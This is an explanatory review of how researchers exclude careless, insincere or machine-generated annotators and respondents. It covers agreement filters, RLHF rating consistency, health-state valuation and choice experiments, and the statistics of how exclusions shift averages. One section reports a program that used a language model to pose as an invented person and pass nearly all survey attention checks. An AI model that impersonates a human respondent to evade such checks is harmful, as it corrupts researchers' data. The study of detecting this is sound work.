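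### A task that suits an agreement filter

An agreement filter is easier to defend when annotators report what a text expresses rather than what they think of it. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) had eight Mechanical Turk workers label each Reddit post or comment as for Brexit, against it or neither. A supporter of Brexit can recognize a comment that opposes it, so workers with unusual political views should not score much lower on agreement than others.

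In the best of the researchers' small trials, 79.8% of labels matched the majority's, but only 74.6% and 71.0% did in the first two full batches. The researchers found that a few prolific workers had labelled comments without reading them, either at random or by a fixed strategy. They flagged anyone whose labels matched the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time. After they had the affected submissions relabelled, agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%. For later batches, they admitted only people who had given at least 20 labels and matched the majority at least half the time.

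Some of the rise in agreement was inevitable, because the rule replaces the people who agree least. A sincere reader should rarely match the majority less than a quarter of the time, so the rule probably flagged few people unfairly, but it could easily miss insincere ones. Someone who picks one of three labels at random matches the majority about a third of the time. In the final data, 77.9% of submissions were "neither", so a worker who always chose that label would usually have passed even the 50% requirement. The 25% rule is best at catching people who keep choosing a rare label, such as "for Brexit", which was the majority's choice for 4.5% of submissions.

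Rizoiu and colleagues also discarded submissions on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, judging the text itself to be ambiguous. In a study of taste, this rule would remove the items that divided opinion most and hide the disagreement the study was meant to measure.

### Testing the filters on annotators labelled as spam

To test agreement filters on subjective tasks, researchers need answers from people identified as insincere. Most studies throw those answers away. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found two usable ones. In the first, DICES-350, 123 people judged the safety of 350 conversations with AI systems on a three-point scale. The original researchers had labelled 19 of these annotators (15%) as spam. The second was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork on a seven-point scale. Of these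 workers, 40 (19%) were labelled as spam.

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by each method, removed more and more people from the bottom, and counted how many annotators each method had classified correctly. Removing nobody correctly classifies 85% of the annotators in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey. A filter can beat that baseline only if more than half of the people it removes have spam labels.

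In the survey, no method beat the baseline at any cutoff. At every cutoff, at least half of the people a filter removed were sincere according to the original labels. In DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat the baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, while CrowdTruth soon fell below it. Accuracy was best when the filters removed 2% to 4%. But 4% of 123 people is about five, so even a perfect filter at that setting would leave 14 of the 19 spam annotators in the data.

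The filters also changed the average answers. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average answer of the remaining annotators with that of everyone without a spam label. In the survey, the gap changed little until a filter had removed 5% of people, then grew. In DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. Shrinking a sample usually widens the gap no matter who is removed, so CrowdTruth's faster growth is better evidence that a filter was removing people with particular views. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of answers the most.

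Fleisig and colleagues then measured how varied each person's own answers were. Most people labeled as spammers resembled sincere annotators in the variety of their answers and in their CrowdTruth and MACE scores. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer throughout. Agreement filters are better suited to finding people whose answers are unusually erratic than people who repeat themselves in this way.

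Removing annotators who answer repetitively would help only a little. Suppose 15% of annotators are insincere, and 40% of them answer repetitively, compared with 2% of sincere annotators. A repetitive annotator would then have about a 78% chance of being insincere, but removing all the repetitive ones would only lower the insincere share from 15% to about 10%. A repeat check would do worse, because people who always give the same answer pass it.

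### Simulated random and repetitive annotators

Fleisig and colleagues repeated the tests with simulated spam to see which kinds of behavior the methods could detect. When the simulated annotators answered at random, all three methods identified them well. Accuracy peaked when the number of annotators removed equalled the number simulated.

The results were much worse for simulated annotators who always gave the most common answer. In DICES-350, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to identify them, but MACE did so perfectly because it can model an annotator who habitually repeats one answer. In the survey, all three methods did worse than removing nobody. One answer was the most common for most survey questions, so MACE treated it as correct and rated the annotators who repeated it as highly competent.

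Kappa's failure in DICES-350 is puzzling. Fleisig and colleagues explain it by saying that someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often. But kappa subtracts chance agreement, so someone who always gives the same answer scores exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary. That should be a low score if sincere annotators agree with each other even slightly more than chance would predict. If two people never vary their answers and both give the same one, kappa is 0 divided by 0, and how the software handled those pairs may have affected the ranking.

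The simulation also covered only annotators who always gave the most common answer. Someone who always gave a rare answer would disagree with almost everyone, so an agreement filter would easily detect them.

The spam labels are uncertain. The original researchers based them on several kinds of evidence, including attention checks and the answers. If they labelled some people as spammers for repeating one answer, the recognizable spammers would naturally be repetitive. Some of the labelled spammers who looked like sincere annotators may have been sincere. The 5% figure is a reason to avoid removing many people, but it comes from only two datasets, and other tasks may have a different limit.

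### Answers written by machines

People who click without reading can't know which of two stories is better, so their answers should at least differ from sincere ones on items where nearly everyone agrees. But a language model can process both stories and give a sensible answer, even though the person who submits it has no opinion about either.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used a language model to complete whole surveys as an invented person. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Its answers were also consistent with one another. For example, invented people with higher incomes reported higher rents, and those over 65 said they had children but spent no time at children's sports events.

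Consistent answers used to be some evidence that a person had read the questions, because keeping answers compatible took attention. A language model can take the previous answers into account when it produces each new one, so the answers can be consistent without anyone holding the views they express. This applies to the complementarity check as much as to a personality questionnaire.

Machine-written answers may also share a bias. On a questionnaire about desire for chaos, Westwood's program never endorsed two of the statements, probably because of safeguards against socially undesirable answers. If many annotators used the same model, this bias would shift the average.

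Agreement with other people doesn't reliably identify language models either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with 165 American crowdworkers on texts from published studies. The models agreed with human annotators about as much as those annotators agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers agreed with those annotators less. Filtering such data by agreement would tend to keep the models and remove the crowdworkers.

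### How common machine-written answers are

Much of the disagreement about this threat comes from treating different behaviors as one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help with some answers, programs that complete a survey when a person gives them a link, and programs that operate inside a survey platform without human involvement. They argue that Westwood showed that a program can complete a survey, but not that it could keep an account on a well-run platform without being noticed. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

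The best evidence on chatbot help comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of 712,930 submissions on Prolific. About 68% of these users had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. In about 55% of those cases, or about one submission in 180 overall, it helped with a subjective or personal answer, such as a preference. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers couldn't see use of other chatbots, or lower, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users.

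The share of survey respondents who fail tests for AI differs widely between platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to people on seven platforms. On Prolific, 6% failed at least one of the five most effective tests, not significantly more than the 2.4% who failed among people surveyed in person. Among 100 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 41% failed.

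A study funded by Prolific found fewer signs of AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

The flagged responses in that study were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests that they came from older, cruder programs. When the researchers had modern chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. A consistency filter could therefore remove many of the machine-written responses found in 2026 and still miss those that are hardest to recognize.

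Even a reliable test for AI can't always show that an answer is insincere. At the end of their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests for AI gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. The researchers concluded that AI responses had inflated the ratings. But people who find the practice acceptable are more likely to do it, so some of the high ratings may have been sincere. Removing those sincere ratings would make the public seem more opposed to the practice than it is.

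### Time and other signals from outside the answers

Because answers are ambiguous, researchers also look at how people produced them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* and found that 44% had noticed AI use in data they had collected from crowdworkers. They most often detected it from a distinctive writing style and unusually fast completion.

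A very short completion time can be strong evidence that an annotator didn't read the material. If the stories in a study contain 2,000 words, someone who finishes in 90 seconds would have had to read more than 1,300 words a minute. Five minutes is harder to interpret, because a quick reader could manage 400 words a minute. A long time proves little, since the person may have left the page open and done something else. Ba and colleagues use time only as a supporting signal because people can do good work quickly.

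Speed is a poor guide to chatbot use in particular. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, longer submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, perhaps because longer studies give people more occasions to use it. A rule against fast workers would miss many of these cases. Even reaction times may be unreliable. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of 39 Prolific participants had reaction times that closely resembled simulated data. This is weaker evidence than directly observing a program respond, but it suggests that researchers can't assume a humanlike reaction time came from a human.

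Other behavior has innocent explanations too. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Some may have wanted a chatbot's answer, but others may have been translating the question or moving their own text. Poor English is also a misleading sign. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted to earn money from surveys.

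Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms by giving 12 tests to 211 people in person. Some tests caught almost no machines, and others flagged more than 16% of the people. The five best tests together flagged 2.4%, or about five people. The most effective test, which was based on typing patterns, flagged none. The true false-alarm rate may be a little higher, because the researchers chose the best tests using the same 211 people.

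Even if the tests wrongly flag only 2.4% of humans, many of the respondents they flag will be human when machines are rare. If one respondent in 100 were a machine and the tests caught every machine, about 70% of flagged respondents would be human. If one in five were a machine, only about 9% would be. A respondent who fails the tests is therefore much more likely to be a machine on a platform with many machines.

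A check on identity can even make a sample worse. In the Pew survey with the trap questions, Mercer also tried keeping only participants whose names and addresses matched a national file of voters. This removed 64% of the sample, and the share of heavy yea-sayers, who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, rose from 7% to 12%. About half of the participants had refused to give their contact details, and 3% of them were heavy yea-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. A commercial screening service lowered the share of heavy yea-sayers to 2% and the share of problematic written answers from 12% to 5%, but it flagged nearly half of the sample. Mercer also cites earlier research in which checks for speed and for repeated choice of the same option missed most bogus respondents.

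A person's record across many studies could be more useful than their behavior in one. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT. Without those 21, the share of submissions involving ChatGPT would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. A platform could look for such people across all their studies, but the approval records that researchers now rely on would not reveal them, because researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT and 99.7% of the others. Among the submissions with a recorded decision, 60 involved ChatGPT even though the instructions prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all of them.

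## What excluding annotators does to the estimate

Excluding annotators at random makes an average less precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. An exclusion rule does so if the people who fail it tend to give higher or lower answers than the people who pass.

### How exclusion moves an average

Let *y* be an annotator's answer, and let *k* be 1 if the researcher keeps that annotator and 0 if not. The average of the kept answers is the average of *ky* divided by the average of *k*, which is the share of people kept. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together:

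Cov(*k*, *y*) = average of *ky* − (average of *k* × average of *y*).

Dividing both sides by the share kept gives

average after exclusion − average before = Cov(*k*, *y*) / share kept.

Excluding annotators shifts the average answer by the share removed divided by the share kept, times the gap between the original average and the average of the annotators removed. For example, removing 20 of 100 annotators raises the average by 20/80 × 10, or 2.5 points, if the answers of those 20 average 10 points below the original average.

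Suppose a study has 100 annotators. Eighty are sincere, and their preference probabilities for X average 65%, which is the target quantity. The other 20 are insincere and average 50%, so the average of all 100 is 62%, or 3 points too low. A filter then removes 12 of the insincere annotators (60%) and 12 of the sincere ones (15%). The average of the remaining annotators depends on which sincere ones the filter removes.

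| Average of the 12 sincere people removed | Average of all 24 people removed | Covariance | Average after exclusion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 57.5 | 1.08 | 63.4 | −1.6 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 2.28 | 65.0 | 0 |
| 35 | 42.5 | 4.68 | 68.2 | +3.2 |

If the sincere people removed are typical, the filter roughly halves the error. If they average 35, the estimate is further from 65 than it was without the filter, even though the filter catches insincere people at four times the rate of sincere ones. Losing sincere people who prefer Y raises the average by 5.3 points, while the eight insincere people who remain lower it by only about 2.1. In this example, the filter improves the estimate as long as the sincere people it removes average between 36 and 74.

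A researcher can't tell from the answers which row applies. In the last row, the average rises from 62 to 68.2, and the 24 people removed average 42.5. If all 24 had been insincere and everyone left were sincere, the numbers would be the same and 68.2 would be correct. A large shift therefore doesn't prove that a filter worked. This also applies to the stronger preferences that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found after filtering the DALL-E annotators.

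The shift also depends on how many people the rule removes. If *r* is the correlation between *k* and *y*, the shift is

*r* × standard deviation of the answers × √(share removed / share kept).

With a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, removing 5% of people moves the average by about 0.5 points, removing half moves it by 2, and removing 69% moves it by 3. Rules that remove few people can therefore distort the average less. This fits the drift that Fleisig and colleagues saw in one survey once a filter had removed more than 5%.

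### When consistent annotators give different answers

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a strong link between how consistently people answered and what they answered. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI model to produce responses that people rate highly.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One person rated a polite reply to the greeting "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from someone with no preference to report. They attributed another 14 to people forming a judgment on the spot from whatever they noticed. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to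 a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. The researchers selected these cases for their large gaps, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

Ghafouri and colleagues also counted large gaps between ratings of similar material. They found that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) differed by at least 15 points. Both counts include reasonable differences. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same response. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings came from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers expected different ratings for four of those seven. About 106 of the 240 large gaps were in the direction they expected.

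The other three pairs are better evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two requests in each pair equivalent. Even so, in 17% of comparisons the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average ratings of these two requests were 80 and 65, so annotators in general may have seen a difference that the one researcher who classified the pairs did not.

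### How the inconsistency ratio works

To score each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues used only the PluriHarms data for their main result. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people from Prolific rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated

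inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings.

The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests.

The half of annotators with lower ratios, who were more consistent, rated the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, and that treating everyone equally makes the combined judgment too lenient. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by 6.6 points, which is half the gap between the two groups. In their summary, they describe filtering as shifting the average by over 13 points, which is the full gap.

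The scale's limit of 100 can make people who rate near the top look more consistent. The ratio divides by each person's own variance, so squeezing all of someone's ratings into a narrow band doesn't lower it, but cutting ratings off at 100 can. Suppose someone rates five requests in each of four themes, giving 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 in each of three serious themes and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in a mild one. Their average ratio is about 0.48. A stricter person sees the same differences but rates every request 30 points higher, capped at 100. Their ratings in the serious themes bunch at the top, and their average ratio is about 0.37. With one serious theme and three mild ones, the same change would raise the ratio from about 0.48 to 0.52. So the limit could explain part of the correlation if most themes are serious. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report checking for this, though they could have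 added points to lenient people's ratings and recalculated the ratios.

Filtering by this ratio can also exclude people for drawing sensible distinctions. Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to everything that touches on children's privacy, and another gives 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a pupil's home address. The second annotator has the higher ratio and the lower average. Someone who typed random numbers would have a ratio of about 1, and so would someone who judged only by severity if every theme had the same mix of mild and severe requests. The 13-point gap could come from careless annotators, discerning ones or a mix, and a filter based on this ratio would remove both groups.

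Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how filtering would affect majority verdicts in small studies. For each request, they repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. They report that filtering reverses 18.6% of verdicts, but 17 of 150 is 11.3%. They seem to have added the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. They don't report how many verdicts would reverse if they kept a random half, which would show how much of the change is due to consistency.

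Because the ratios form a continuous range, the size of any shift depends on where the researcher puts the cutoff. Checking the sample's demographics would not reveal the shift, because age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted anyone's ratio. A filtered sample could have nearly the same demographic mix and still be much stricter. Li and colleagues found that personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, so two groups with identical demographics can hold quite different views.

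Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve an AI model trained on the ratings. Testing this would require a standard other than the consistent annotators' ratings.

### Exclusions in health valuation

Health economists face the same problem when they ask the public how bad different states of health would be. Health services average their answers to compare treatments, so excluding people can affect which treatments look worth paying for. In time trade-off, a common method, a person compares ten years in poor health with a shorter life in full health. Someone who thinks five years in full health are as good as ten in poor health values poor health at 5/10, or 0.5. Full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0.

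In health state valuation studies, researchers can check some answers for consistency, because a health state that is worse than another in every respect shouldn't get a higher value. They often exclude people whose values break this rule. *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies* (Engel, Bansback and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 76 analyses, which excluded between 0% and 65% of respondents. The excluded people tended to be older, less educated and less healthy. In an earlier conference summary of the review, Engel and colleagues describe a tradeoff between data quality and how well the data represent society.

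In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) wanted to exclude as few people as possible. They interviewed 996 people in England about health states described by the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that covers five aspects of health with five levels of severity each. They excluded 84 people, or 8% of the sample, of whom 23 gave all ten states the same value and 61 valued the worst possible state at least as highly as the mildest one they saw.

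Their figures imply that this rule removed about 18% of people whose main language wasn't English, compared with 8% of those whose main language was. It also removed about 14% of people whose health limited them a lot, compared with 8% of those with no such limits. Because the two groups with higher removal rates were small, the make-up of the whole sample barely changed. The answers also varied with who conducted the interview, so some strange values may have been the interviewer's fault. Devlin and colleagues retrained interviewers whose data looked poor during the study, which can prevent bad answers without excluding anyone.

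Some people value every health state at 1 because they refuse to give up any years of life for better health. The English rule excluded them, but *The impact of adding an extra dimension to a preference-based measure*, a study of asthma, excluded people with identical values only if those values were below 1. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, cites research in which an average of 57% of respondents refused to trade any time, and argues that excluding them is inappropriate. It also warns that excluding everyone who values a mild state below a severe one could remove up to half of a sample.

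### How many exclusions are too many?

Ruzsa, Rencz and Brodszky (2022) had to decide what to do with much worse data in *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*. They asked 2,001 Hungarians in an online survey to value five health states caused by skin disease. Respondents spent five seconds or less on 21% of the valuations. Nearly half of those who didn't give every state the same value rated at least one milder state below the worst possible one.

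Ruzsa and colleagues set aside 317 people who refused to trade any time and screened the other 1,684. They removed 296 who gave five identical values, 656 who answered too fast or too inconsistently, and 207 whose answers they considered uninformative. That left 525, or 31% of those screened. Speed and inconsistency had no established cutoffs, so they tried a range of cutoffs and chose among them with a statistical procedure.

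They were reassured that the sample's demographics had changed little. The share of people over 45 rose from 56.5% to 60.8%, and the share with degrees from 18.9% to 22.0%. Similar demographics are weak evidence that the answers stayed the same, as the harm ratings show. With 69% of people removed, even a weak correlation between passing the screening and valuing skin disease highly would noticeably move the average.

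How Ruzsa and colleagues counted people who refused to trade mattered even more. Among the 525 who stayed, the estimated value of the worst skin condition was 0.50. They then added back the 317 refusers at their share of the original sample (16%), which raised the value to 0.58. Using the refusers' share of the final sample (38%) would have raised it to 0.69. Using the original share assumes that the excluded people would have answered like the 525 if they had taken more care.

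Ruzsa and colleagues screened only the other participants for speed, so some of the refusers may have been careless too. They randomly assigned people to 18 versions of the survey, each with a different set of states. The share who refused to trade varied from 8% to 27% across versions, which is more variation than chance would explain. If people had refused purely on principle, the share should have been about the same in every version.

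Researchers also disagree about which inconsistencies are serious enough to justify excluding someone. *In search of a 'pan-European value set'* reports that researchers in Spain, Poland and Portugal excluded people only if they valued a worse state more than 0.5 above a better one. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, a study of an inherited disorder, compared seven exclusion rules. The health states stayed in the same order under all seven, but their values changed. The values were highest when the researchers removed people who hadn't rated pain as the least severe state, and lowest when they also removed everyone who had answered very fast or given identical values. The extra people removed by the stricter rule must therefore have given higher values than those who remained, and tightening a rule can change whether it raises or lowers the average.

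### Why exclusions often change little in choice experiments

In a choice experiment, each respondent chooses between imaginary options, such as two insurance plans, and researchers infer how much each feature matters. Researchers often repeat one question to see whether people answer consistently. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2023) did this with 390 people in Hubei, China, in *Preferences for public long-term care insurance among middle-aged and elderly residents*, and 25 people changed their answer. Excluding those 25 didn't change which features were statistically significant, so Ma and colleagues kept everyone.

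Other studies have found much the same. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian study of 161 people, found that 23% failed a repeated question and that excluding them did not change the relative importance of the features. *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* excluded the 16.6% of people who were inconsistent more than once and found no notable differences.

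These comparisons don't show that careless answers are harmless, because people who choose at random between two options pass a single repeated question half the time. If all 25 failures in Hubei came from random choosers, about 25 more random choosers passed and stayed in both versions of the analysis. A feature can also remain statistically significant while its estimated importance changes.

Results of this kind should be stable, though, because random answers shrink every preference by the same proportion. Suppose 80% of sincere people choose a plan because it offers home care, and 60% choose a plan because it is cheaper. If one respondent in five chooses at random, the figures fall to 74% and 58%. Both preferences look weaker, but home care still moves people three times as far from an even split as price does (24 points against 8). The same goes for SPA, so a researcher who only wants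 to know which system people prefer may lose little by keeping careless annotators, as long as their answers average 50.

### The case against deleting "irrational" answers

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, object to excluding people who fail tests of rationality, for example by choosing an option that offers less of something good. They warn that excluding these people can remove valid preferences, leave an unrepresentative sample and reduce statistical power. They also argue that random utility theory, the standard theory behind these experiments, may be able to account for such answers.

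In random utility theory, the value a person places on an option has a stable part and a random part, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. In the usual version, someone whose stable values favor A by 2 units chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the random part changes from one occasion to the next, this person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. The theory therefore predicts that an attentive person will occasionally reverse an answer, and the analysis already allows for this.

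In a study by Heidenreich, Ross and colleagues (2022), *Preferences of patients for benefits and risks of insomnia medications*, 79% of the 602 insomnia patients passed a repeated question, and 95% passed a test in which one treatment was better in every way. Inattention alone would have caused about the same number of failures on both tests, so many of the patients who failed the repeated question were probably unsure which treatment they preferred. Heidenreich and colleagues kept all the patients in their analysis to avoid selection bias.

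In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) asked people to think aloud as they made their choices, to find the reasons behind strange answers. Some people whom the rationality tests labeled irrational made comments that made sense. Some preferred to pay more for a medical test because they assumed a more expensive one would be better. Others seemed to take a shortcut by considering only one feature, but said they cared about that feature very strongly. These people answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers had in mind, or had stronger views than the researchers expected. Excluding them would leave a sample of people who shared the researchers' assumptions.

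Keeping careless answers can also bias the result. Suppose one person in five values every health state at 0.5 without reading the description. A mild state that others value at 0.9 then averages 0.82, and a severe state that others value at 0.1 averages 0.18. A treatment that takes a patient from the severe state to the mild one appears to add 0.64 instead of 0.80, a fifth less than its real benefit. Devlin and colleagues defend their exclusions on similar grounds. They argue that keeping answers that clearly didn't reflect people's preferences would have forced them to use a statistical model they knew to be wrong or to make arbitrary assumptions.

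Both arguments can be right, but about different people. Lancsar and Louviere's objection is strongest when the only evidence against someone is an unexpected preference or a single reversal. It is much weaker for someone who values five descriptions of illness in a few seconds each, because unusual values don't explain that speed.

### Excluding people who fail attention checks

An attention check asks for something unrelated to the person's preferences, such as selecting "moderately disagree" on a certain line. Someone with unusual taste can pass as easily as anyone else, so the check avoids the main problem with rationality tests. But excluding people who fail can still shift the average if those who lose concentration or struggle with the language have different preferences from the rest. For example, a study with long texts might lose many of the annotators who dislike long texts.

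Excluding annotators matters especially when a different group rates each system. Suppose 100 people read only a wordy system's stories. Sixty like them and rate them 80, while forty find them tedious and rate them 40, so the average is 64. If half of the bored readers then fail an attention check, excluding them raises the average to 70. A group that reads a system with shorter stories would lose fewer of its critics, so the comparison would favor the wordy system. Placing the check before the stories avoids this, but researchers can then no longer use it to tell who read them.

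Researchers often combine attention checks with rules that depend on the answers, which makes it hard to know what each rule contributes. *Treatment preferences among Japanese patients and physicians*, a study of lung cancer treatment, excluded people who failed attention questions, finished in under seven minutes, or rated their own understanding of the task below six out of ten. The self-rating rule removes people who admit to being confused but keeps equally confused people who don't.

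Ghafouri and colleagues write that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed an attention check, as one would expect if some people have no settled preference however carefully they read. Passing also doesn't guarantee that the annotator is human, since Westwood's program passed nearly every check.

*Benefits beyond health in the willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life-year* reports its main results both with and without the people it excluded. Its exclusion rules, set in advance, removed 238 people who answered too fast and 37 who refused on principle to name a price, leaving 890. When a study reports an average both ways, along with the number of people removed, a reader can work out the average for those people. For example, if removing 24 of 100 annotators raises the average from 62 to 63.4, the 24 must have averaged about 57.5.

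## Many different annotators or a few experts

For SPA, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky advise against hiring a few experts instead of hiring many crowdworkers and filtering out the careless ones. The aim is to estimate a population's preference, so they want judgments from many different people, not mostly from "a few talented annotators."

### Variation between people and within them

Answers to a question of taste vary for two reasons. People have different tastes, and one person's answers also vary from one occasion to the next. If *n* people chosen at random make *k* judgments each, then

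variance of the average = between-person variance / *n* + within-person variance / (*n* × *k*).

The standard error is the square root of this figure. Asking the same people for more judgments shrinks only the second part.

Suppose the variance between people and the variance within each person's answers are both 0.04. People's settled preference probabilities then typically lie about 0.2 from the population average, and each answer lies about 0.2 from that person's settled view. If 100 people judge once each, the variance of the average is 0.0004 + 0.0004, and the standard error is 0.028. If five experts judge 100 times each, the variance is 0.008 + 0.00008, and the standard error is 0.090. The experts supply five times as many judgments, but the standard error is more than three times as large. Even with unlimited judgments from the same five experts, it would fall only to 0.089, the same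 as for ten people judging once each.

The experts give a smaller standard error when people hardly differ. The table shows the standard error for three levels of between-person variance, with within-person variance fixed at 0.04.

| Between-person variance | 100 people, one judgment each | Five experts, 100 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.028 | 0.090 |
| 0.0017 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.0004 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

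The two designs are equally precise when the variance in people's settled views is 0.0017, which means those views typically differ from the average by about four percentage points. This comparison treats the experts as a random sample of the population. Real experts may have similar tastes because they share the same training, in which case they would agree with one another and could all differ from the public.

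Treating the experts' 500 judgments as if they came from 500 people would give a standard error about a seventh of the true figure. Single answers in the first row of the table have a standard deviation of about 0.28, and dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 0.013. A lead of five points for system X would then look highly significant, although another five experts might easily prefer Y.

To measure each variance separately, a researcher needs to ask the same people the same questions more than once, because single answers show only their total. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics reported measuring whether annotators gave consistent answers at different times.

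### The cost of another annotator

In the story study, 100 payments of $5 came to $500 before platform fees, or $5.56 for each of the 90 people kept. In the image study, 60 payments of $3 yielded only 29 usable annotators at $6.21 each, so the exclusions more than doubled the cost of a usable set of answers.

Every newcomer has to read the instructions before giving a useful answer, whereas someone who already knows the task can start at once. Let *f* be the cost of taking on a new person and *c* the cost of each judgment. For a fixed budget, the most precise average comes from asking each person for about

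*k* = √(within-person variance / between-person variance × *f*/*c*)

judgments. Suppose that, of the $5 in the story study, $1 pays for the instructions and $4 for reading the stories and answering. If the two variances are equal, *k* is √(1/4), or 0.5. Nobody can give half a judgment, so the researcher should ask each person once and spend the rest of the money on new people. Short tasks favor more answers per person. If labeling a comment costs 5 cents and the instructions still cost $1, *k* is about 4.5. It rises to about 45 if the between-person variance is only a hundredth of the within-person variance.

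Screening makes each new annotator more expensive. If half of all applicants pass a paid test that costs $1, each accepted annotator costs an extra $2. Making sure that every annotator is a different person also takes effort. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky collected answers in small batches to stop anyone from taking part twice.

Researchers also learn little about how reliable each newcomer is. The story study asked each annotator only ten questions, and a repeat check would have to repeat about that many just to catch people who answer at random. A researcher can therefore assess five experts well but can hardly assess 100 newcomers one by one. But a single unreliable person distorts the average of a large group much less. An answer that is 50 points too high raises the average of 100 people by half a point and the average of five experts by ten points.

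### Experts and crowdworkers as judges of stories

Some early studies of machine-written stories gave researchers good reason to distrust crowdworkers. In *STORIUM* (2020), Mechanical Turk workers rated passages that an AI system had written to continue a story. They agreed very little, even about fluency, and most had not read the story that the passages continued. All of them had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. Their recorded working time averaged ten minutes, which was long enough to read everything. But many workers had accepted several tasks at once, waited a few minutes and then submitted them in quick succession, so a rule against short recorded times would have missed them.

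*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers on tasks such as writing stories and poems, and found that most left out crucial details of how the researchers had used Mechanical Turk. It also compared crowdworkers with English teachers. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reports that the crowdworkers showed no preference for human-written stories when they rated them separately from machine-written ones, while teachers clearly preferred the human stories under the same conditions. The 2023 study recruited its own teachers, who preferred human stories to those of GPT-2 on every quality except grammar, where the difference was less clear.

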